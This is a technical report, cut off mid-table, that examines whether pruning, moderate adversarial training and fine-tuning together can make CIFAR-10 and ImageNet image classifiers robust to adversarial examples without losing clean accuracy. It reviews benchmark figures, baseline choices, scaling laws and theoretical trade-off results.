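# Whether pruning, moderate adversarial training and fine-tuning can together make a neural network robust without losing clean accuracy

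## What is being asked, and what would count as success?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes its answer using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make even an accurate network choose the wrong class. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

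The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on altered pictures. It makes networks considerably harder to fool, but usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. This report is about whether three measures together can remove that loss of accuracy: pruning (deleting some of the weights), moderate adversarial training, and fine-tuning (a further round of training at the end).

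Researchers have had this aim since at least 2014, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that nobody had yet built a model that resisted adversarial examples and kept state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the problem of defence as learning a classifier that does well on both clean and adversarial inputs. Losing clean accuracy matters in practice because many classifiers are rarely attacked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that any fall in clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are improbable and mistakes under attack do little harm.

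### Measuring an attack and a defence

The input x is a list of pixel values scaled to the range 0 to 1, y is its correct class, and δ is the attacker's change to x. The changed input, x + δ, is an adversarial example if the network assigns it a class other than y and the size of δ stays within a perturbation budget, ε.

Researchers mostly measure that size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to about 0.031, or 3% of the full range. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009.

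*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses the same two budgets for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such small changes can do harm using a linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε = 8/255, m = 0.05 and n = 3,072, the sum grows by about 4.8, although each input has moved by only about 3%. The researchers argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

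Clean accuracy, which many papers call "standard" or "natural" accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave an input unaltered.

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because checking every permitted change to an input is computationally infeasible. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more inputs. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is, especially under gradient masking, where the defence hides the gradients that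 the attack needs to find damaging changes.

AutoAttack is the usual safeguard against overestimating robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks that need no tuning by hand. Two follow the network's gradients with self-adjusting step sizes, another searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the last uses only the network's outputs, without gradients. Each attack runs on the inputs that withstood the earlier ones. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. An adaptive attack, designed for one particular defence, can sometimes lower the figure further.

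### Adversarial training, one step at a time

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. With θ for the weights, f for the network and L for the loss, the aim is:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses small. Normal training uses the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

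Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing each input value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then returns any value that exceeds the budget to within it.

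For example, a toy classifier with two inputs could have the score 2x₁ − 2x₂, where a positive score means class A, and the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)) when the true class is A. The input is (0.50, 0.40), its true class is A, the budget is 0.10 and the step is 0.04. The loss rises when x₁ falls or x₂ rises, so each step subtracts 0.04 from x₁ and adds 0.04 to x₂.

| Step | Input after projection | Score | Loss | Answer |
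|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44) | 0.04 | 0.67 | A |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.48) | −0.12 | 0.75 | not A |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.50) | −0.20 | 0.80 | not A |

The third step would have reached (0.38, 0.52), which is 0.12 from the start in each value, so the projection cut each change back to 0.10, giving (0.40, 0.50). Adversarial training would now update the weights to lower the loss at that point, then attack the new weights, and so on through the whole training set.

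On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their wide network scored 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under PGD after normal training, and 87.3% and 45.8% after adversarial training. The question here is whether a network can become robust without a drop in clean accuracy like this one, of about eight points.

Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network with FGSM, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked images but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones.

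### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of the field by Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), represents this with a mask m that holds a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed. The pruned network uses the entry-by-entry product m ⊙ θ, where θ is the original weights. Sparsity is the fraction of zeros, and a network with nothing removed is called dense. The simplest rule removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. For the five weights 0.80, −0.05, 0.31, −0.62 and 0.02, this rule gives the mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) at 40% sparsity. Other rules score each weight by its effect on the loss, and structured pruning removes whole filters or channels instead of individual weights.

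Pruning usually hurts performance at first, so the classical method is to train a dense network, prune it, and then fine-tune the remaining network. Fine-tuning on attacked inputs instead of ordinary ones is called adversarial fine-tuning. Piras and colleagues found 26 methods for making pruned networks robust. Nearly all of those that prune after training use adversarial training both before and after pruning.

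Pruning is easy to confuse with activation sparsity and sparse fine-tuning. Activation sparsity zeroes or flattens the signals inside a network but leaves its weights alone. Sparse fine-tuning keeps all the weights but updates only a few. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), for example, applies a mask to the updates so that adversarial training changes about 5% of the weights. The other 95% keep their earlier values, so the finished network is still dense.

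### What "mild" and "moderate" mean in numbers

Neither "mild" nor "moderate" has a fixed meaning in the literature. For pruning, "mild" can reasonably mean a sparsity of up to about 50%. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) provides some support for a limit near that level in simulated robot control. On one task, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights were gone, after which ordinary performance suffered. On another it collapsed past 50%, while a third tolerated about 70%. The safe amount therefore depends on the task, and 50% is more a convention than a threshold. Many image-classification experiments prune much more heavily. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for example, treats 80% and 90% as routine levels.

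Moderate adversarial training can take several forms:

- A smaller budget in training, such as 2/255 or 4/255 on CIFAR-10, where 8/255 is usual. On ImageNet 4/255 is already the full standard budget, so the same number can be moderate on one dataset and ordinary on another.
- A lower weight on the robust part of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture, half of it the loss on clean inputs and half the loss on attacked ones. Raising the clean share moves training back towards the normal kind.
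- A separate budget for each training example, for instance a smaller one for pictures that the network already finds hard.

The test has to stay the same even though all of these change the training. A network trained at 2/255 will look better when the attack is also limited to 2/255, but that result is weak evidence of how it would perform at 8/255.

### Three tests of "no loss"

The method removes up to about half of a network's weights, trains the network against attacks milder than the standard ones, and fine-tunes it. The question is whether the resulting network can be about as robust as a dense, adversarially trained one under AutoAttack at the standard budget, with no loss of clean accuracy.

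Everything then depends on what the clean accuracy is compared with. There are three candidates:

- The dense adversarially trained network. Matching it shows that pruning did no further damage. The damage from adversarial training itself may still be there in full.
- The standard baseline, a normally trained network with the same architecture and the same data. Matching it shows that robustness cost nothing, which is what most readers will take "no loss" to mean.
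- The best normally trained model of any design. This is the comparison for a buyer who could deploy any model at all. It is also the harshest, because it charges the robust network for every difference in architecture and training data as well.

Some invented figures show how far apart these verdicts can be.

| Network (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
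| Best normally trained model | 99.5% | 0% |
| Standard baseline | 95.0% | 0% |
| Dense, adversarially trained | 87.0% | 50.0% |
| Combined method | 87.2% | 50.1% |
| Combined method, very small training budget | 94.8% | 15.0% |

A paper on the combined method could truthfully report no loss of clean accuracy compared with dense adversarial training, even though the method's clean accuracy is 7.8 points below the standard baseline and 12.3 below the best model. The last row shows almost the same clean accuracy as the baseline, but most of the robustness is gone. Without a minimum robust accuracy, the question is trivial, because a normally trained network also loses no clean accuracy.

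Real results can show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues report that a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, reached 81.15% clean accuracy after dense adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One of their versions with 90% of the weights removed matched that figure and lost only about one point of robust accuracy under PGD, so it clearly succeeds when compared with the dense robust network. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with normally trained ones, reports 93.02% for a normally trained ResNet-18. The gap of about 12 points is approximate because the two figures come from different training set-ups, but it is far too large for that difference alone to explain.

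Bunzel points out that papers on robustness rarely report the clean accuracy of a normally trained network, because they compare new robust models with older robust ones. A fair baseline can therefore be hard to find afterwards. For roughly half of the models in VanillaBench, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and had to substitute one for a related architecture. If the robust network was trained on extra data, the baseline should be too.

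Very small differences deserve little weight in any of these comparisons. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so for a model with 95% accuracy the sampling error alone is about 0.2 percentage points, and repeated training runs add more variation. A shortfall of a few tenths of a point is therefore compatible with no loss, unlike a shortfall of several points.

### Why the combination might work

Each of the three measures might repair a weakness of another. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. In Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18, robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 51.1% to 43.6% at the end of training. Pruning might help, since *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a form of regularisation, which keeps a network from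 fitting noise. Pruning also damages the network, but fine-tuning might repair it. *Beyond Pruning Criteria* (2024) reports that fine-tuning, especially adversarial fine-tuning, did most to restore both clean accuracy and robustness, while the rule for choosing which weights to prune made little difference. Fine-tuning might also recover clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, which is the purpose of the method in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). If the adversarial training is moderate, less clean accuracy should be lost in the first place.

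The measures may also interfere with each other. Robust classification seems to need more capacity than ordinary classification, and pruning reduces capacity. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points in the wide network and 13.3 in a narrower one. Fine-tuning may not reliably repair the damage either. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes pruning whole structures from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and then fine-tuning it. Robustness deteriorated much faster than standard accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial.

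## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost today?

Depending on which published figures are compared, robust networks lose anywhere from zero to about twelve percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of this spread comes from which normally trained network is the baseline and how much data the robust network was trained on.

### The average over 186 models

The broadest comparison comes from Bunzel, who took 186 models from four tracks of the RobustBench leaderboard. He subtracted the accuracy of a normally trained reference from each model's clean accuracy, so a negative result is a loss. Several references come from Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark results: the best normally trained model, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best that existed in the year the robust model appeared. Another reference has the same architecture as the robust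 model or a similar one, which makes it the closest to a standard baseline.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
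| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Matching models by year barely changes the gap to the best model, because the collection's best normally trained models date from 2020 for CIFAR-10 and 2022 for ImageNet.

Bunzel calls a baseline a direct match if it comes from exactly the same architecture and a proxy if it comes from a related one. There are 90 direct matches and 94 proxies, and two models have neither.

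The proxies seem to be wrong for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is much harder than CIFAR-10. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is Bunzel's figure for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. (The two numbers in the name give the network's depth in layers and a multiplier for its width.) Bunzel's baseline for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is only 80.75%. The average of −17.47 therefore probably overstates the loss, and −13.96, from the ten direct matches, is the safer figure.

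These averages also reflect the field's history more than its present state, because entries go back to 2018. A few have almost no robustness under AutoAttack. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, the smallest loss of clean accuracy among direct matches is 2.18 points, for a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy but only 1.35% robust accuracy.

### The models that beat their baseline

Bunzel reports two robust models with higher clean accuracy than their architecture-matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither result holds up, so neither is an example of gaining robustness without losing clean accuracy.

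The ImageNet case appears to be a normally trained network. The model tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the leaderboard have 30 ImageNet entries. The last is an ordinary ResNet-50, included for comparison, with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from the software library Torchvision, which lists the same network at 76.13%, exactly 0.39 points lower. Bunzel's mean clean accuracy of 73.12% also matches the tables only if this entry is counted as one of the 30 robust models. Without it, the mean loss on ImageNet rises from 8.5 to about 8.8 points.

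In the CIFAR-10 case, the model is robust but its baseline is weak. The figures fit a WideResNet-70-16 from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which has 95.74% clean and 82.32% robust accuracy. Its proxy baseline is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, with 95.34% clean accuracy. The robust model is 0.26 points behind Bunzel's 96.0% baseline for another smaller network, the WideResNet-28-10. It was also trained on images from outside CIFAR-10, unlike that baseline. Two other ℓ2 models, at 95.54% and 95.51%, also beat the proxy, so it is probably too low for all three.

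In the closest direct comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 95.16% clean accuracy and 83.68% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its clean accuracy is 0.84 points below the 96.0% baseline, which is about the smallest loss measured for an ordinary adversarially trained network. However, this ℓ2 budget is a weaker threat than the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the network was trained on 50 million synthetic images.

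### The best ordinary networks

In April 2026, the leading single network on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track of RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks it first. The leaderboard also lists a normally trained WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Taken at face value, the difference between these two entries suggests that robustness lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

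That comparison favors the robust network, which is far larger than the normal one and was trained on far more images. The listed normal network is also weak for its architecture, scoring 1.2 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses. The robust network's clean accuracy is 2.3 points below that 96.0% and 5.8 points below the 99.5% of the best normally trained model of any design.

The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the track has 67.73% robust accuracy and 92.16% clean accuracy, 3.8 points below the 96.0% clean baseline for that architecture. Another loses only 2.3 points, with 93.69% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is lower, at 63.89%. Two ensembles that combine a robust network with a normal one exceed 95% clean accuracy, as does one recent single network described below. The ensembles are discussed later, with other methods that claim almost no loss.

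Robust models lose more clean accuracy on harder datasets. The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Among direct matches on CIFAR-100, the smallest loss in clean accuracy is 6.9 points, for a WideResNet-28-10 with 73.85% against a baseline of 80.75%. On ImageNet, the top entries in the tables from Croce and colleagues have about 79% clean and 60% robust accuracy, but their robustness is measured at half the ℓ∞ budget used for CIFAR.

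### What narrowed the gap

The leaderboard's entry for the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher, and its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher. So the two have risen together over time, although at any given moment a trainer can usually increase one by accepting less of the other.

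Much of the improvement came from synthetic data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps. They trained it only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, then used it to generate millions of new labelled ones. Each batch used to train the classifier mixed real and generated images in a fixed ratio, and the number of training steps stayed the same however many generated images were available. The differences below, all for a WideResNet-28-10, therefore come from more varied training images, not longer training.

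| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy from best point to end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | −9.08 |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | −5.43 |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | −0.02 |

The last column measures robust overfitting, which disappears at around half a million generated images. Pruning has less to fix when synthetic data has already removed this overfitting.

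The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. When Wang and colleagues cut the generator from 20 steps to 5, its images became noticeably less like real ones by the usual statistical measure. With a million images, clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 88.92% and robust accuracy from 63.35% to 57.78%.

Using more than a million images helped this network little unless it also trained for longer. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs (counting every 50,000 training images as one epoch) raised clean accuracy from 91.27% to 92.58% and robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million images.

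The WideResNet-28-10 loses about 11.5 points of clean accuracy from the 96.0% baseline when it trains on CIFAR-10 alone, and about 3.5 after long training with 20 million generated images, so data and compute together recovered about eight points. As a rough guide, pruning, milder attacks and fine-tuning would have to recover most of those eight points if they used no synthetic data. Alternatively, they could start from a network already trained with that data and try to reduce the remaining loss of about 3.5 points.

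### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the current leader and tried to predict where this route ends. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula for the resulting loss. For synthetic data of perfect quality it is:

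L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and E stays constant. The fit suggests enlarging the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so four times the compute should go into roughly twice the weights and twice the images.

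By this standard, earlier record networks were too large for the data they had. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute that had trained the WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights, to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million, on more images. The smaller network reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as the larger network's, and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher. They also estimate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. A pruned network should therefore have to beat both the large dense network it came from and a small dense network trained for longer.

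Training the record network took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Each update in adversarial training first needs an attack, so with the usual ten attack steps it takes about nine times as much computation as an update in normal training. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as the record network used.

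To see whether a ceiling below 100% made sense, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked versions by eye. Assuming people would get all of the other 7,371 images right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had left no recognisable object of the original class or had made the image look like another class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

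The human sample was small and not very independent, since it consisted of three people from the research team. The assumption about the other 7,371 images can only raise the human estimate. The attacks also targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure human accuracy under attacks designed to fool people. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because a budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change what a picture shows.

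The ceiling applies to robust accuracy and doesn't determine how high clean accuracy can go, though the two may be connected. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that attacks during training also produce invalid images. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like something else, a network trained to call it a horse is learning from a wrong label, which could plausibly reduce clean accuracy somewhat. A smaller attack budget during training should produce fewer such pictures, which would be one reason for moderate adversarial training to help.

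### Progress since 2024

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) is the strongest successor. Most earlier attempts to improve adversarial training with diffusion models used them only to generate images. Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model's internal representations, which are varied and somewhat resistant to small changes. During adversarial training, they added a second loss that is lower when the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image resembles the diffusion model's representation of the original. The diffusion model is not needed after training.

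The best CIFAR-10 network trained with the new loss is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. With 50 million synthetic images, it reached 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with the leaderboard's top network, it has 1.45 points more clean accuracy and 1.7 points less robust accuracy. Part of this result comes from the architecture, since the same transformer reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy without the new loss.

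The new loss helped most where data was scarce. It raised a WideResNet-34-10 trained without synthetic images from 84.62% to 89.18% clean accuracy, and from 55.27% to 57.71% robust accuracy. Changing the loss alone recovered more than four points of clean accuracy, which is encouraging for methods meant to preserve accuracy without hundreds of millions of images. On ImageNet, the best results from Huang and colleagues were 76.86% clean accuracy with one network and 56.42% robust accuracy with another. Both networks' clean accuracy is more than six points below 83.12%, the median architecture-matched baseline for that track.

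*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), another scaling study, reports that attacks succeed about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in model size. That figure is an average over attacks such as random changes, geometric masks and corrupted images. None of these searches for the most damaging change within a small size limit, as AutoAttack does, so the result is less relevant here than the paper's title suggests.

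### Why extra data hides part of the cost

The robust transformer's clean accuracy of 95.13% is higher than the 94.78% of the normally trained network on the leaderboard. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because the normally trained network has a different architecture and was trained without the 50 million synthetic images.

Let S₀ be the clean accuracy of the listed normal network, R the clean accuracy of the robust network, and S₁ the clean accuracy that the robust network's architecture would reach after normal training on the same enlarged dataset. The leaderboard shows S₀ − R. The cost of robustness is S₁ − R, which equals:

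(S₀ − R) + (S₁ − S₀)

The second bracket is the accuracy a normal network would gain from the same data and design. For the WideResNet-94-16, the first bracket is 94.78 − 93.68 = 1.1 points. If normal training with the same resources reached 97% (an invented figure), the second bracket would add 2.2 points, and the true loss of clean accuracy would be 3.3 points.

The RobustBench leaderboard labels the WideResNet-94-16 as using no extra data because it doesn't count the synthetic images the model was trained on as an outside dataset. A reader could reasonably mistake a normal network trained on 50,000 photographs for a fair comparison.

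The size of the second bracket is hard to estimate. Synthetic images may help normal training much less than adversarial training, since normal training suffers less from a shortage of data and has less room to improve. If so, the true loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be close to the one or two points that the simple comparison suggests. But normally trained networks of other designs reach 99.5%, so the loss could also be several times larger.

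Training the same architecture normally on the same images and comparing the results could show how much clean accuracy any given robust network has lost. Bunzel notes that no accuracy has been published for a normally trained WideResNet-70-16 or WideResNet-94-16, and the main comparisons by Huang and colleagues are only between adversarially trained networks. The missing runs would take little compute by the standards of the field, since each training step would need about a ninth as much as in the adversarial run.

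## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable in theory?

Every strongly robust network so far has lost some clean accuracy, but that doesn't prove the loss is unavoidable. Theorists have built artificial datasets on which it provably is, but nobody has proved whether it is unavoidable for real photographs. The evidence suggests that much of the loss comes from limited data and from how people train the networks.

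### A dataset where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave the best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable. They invented a dataset in which each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- A large number d of weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

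A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of the weak features predicts the label well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, the average is about five percentage points more accurate than the reliable feature, so normal training will rely on the average.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. Their average then has mean −0.03y and gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't flip the reliable feature, because a change of 0.06 isn't enough to turn +1 into −1.

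Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. The proof depends on inputs where x₁ and the weak features disagree. The classifier cannot distinguish clean inputs of this kind, where x₁ is wrong (probability 1 − p), from attacked ones, where x₁ is right (probability p).

Suppose the classifier follows x₁ in a share B of the cases where x₁ and the other features disagree. It then misclassifies at least (1 − p)B of clean inputs, so B can be at most δ/(1 − p). Under attack, following x₁ gives the right answer on pB of inputs, which is at most δp/(1 − p). The classifier could also give the opposite answer when both kinds of feature agree, but this gains less robustness for the same loss of clean accuracy.

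For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, B is at most 0.01/0.05 = 20%, and robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

| Clean accuracy (p = 0.95) | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum possible robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% on both. More data can't raise this limit, because it applies to every possible classifier.

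### What the proof assumes

The result holds only if the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the attack budget is at least 2η. If p were 1, a classifier could use x₁ alone and have perfect clean and robust accuracy. With a budget of 0.01 in the example above, the average after the attack would still have mean 0.02y and give the right label 97.7% of the time.

The most important assumption is that all the information missing from x₁ lies in features that the attacker can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. Their theorem therefore shows that an unavoidable loss is possible, but not that it occurs with photographs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can lose a fixed amount of clean accuracy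 even with unlimited data, but the proof is for normally distributed classes, so it doesn't show that the loss occurs with photographs either.

To see whether real data resembles their model, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in the MNIST dataset. Normal training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, and a larger budget implies a higher cut-off. They then trained a classifier normally on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

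This is a theoretical reason to expect pruning to help, since dropping a pixel from a linear classifier is the same as setting its weight to zero. But restoring the weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, so there was a trade-off here too. The analogy is also looser for deep networks, where a single weight rarely corresponds to a single pixel.

### Natural error and boundary error

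*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* offers a way to keep account of the two kinds of accuracy:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can change its answer. In the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, normal training gave a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 91.7%. Adversarial training raised natural error by 7.9 points, to 12.7%, and cut boundary error by 50.2 points, to 41.5%.

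The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't prove that one error must rise when the other falls. The paper gives an artificial example where this happens. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" does better under attack, with 50% error on both measures.

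The same paper introduced a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average of:

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′))

The attacked input x′ can be any input within the budget around x. The first term is low when the network classifies x correctly, and the second is low when its answers on x and x′ agree, whether or not they are correct. The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, controls the trade-off between natural error and boundary error. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

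| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean points lost per robust point gained since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 2.2 |

Gaining the last few points of robustness lowers clean accuracy by far the most. The loss also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. Because the loss varies in this way, it does not follow a fixed law relating accuracy and robustness.

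### Are the classes too close together?

If two images of different classes can be altered into the same image within the allowed perturbation, no classifier can be robust on both. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses such pairs to calculate a minimum robust error for any classifier. The stripes in the TRADES example are an extreme case.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images have this problem. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class by ℓ∞ distance. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones.

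| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training image | Usual budget ε | Training distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

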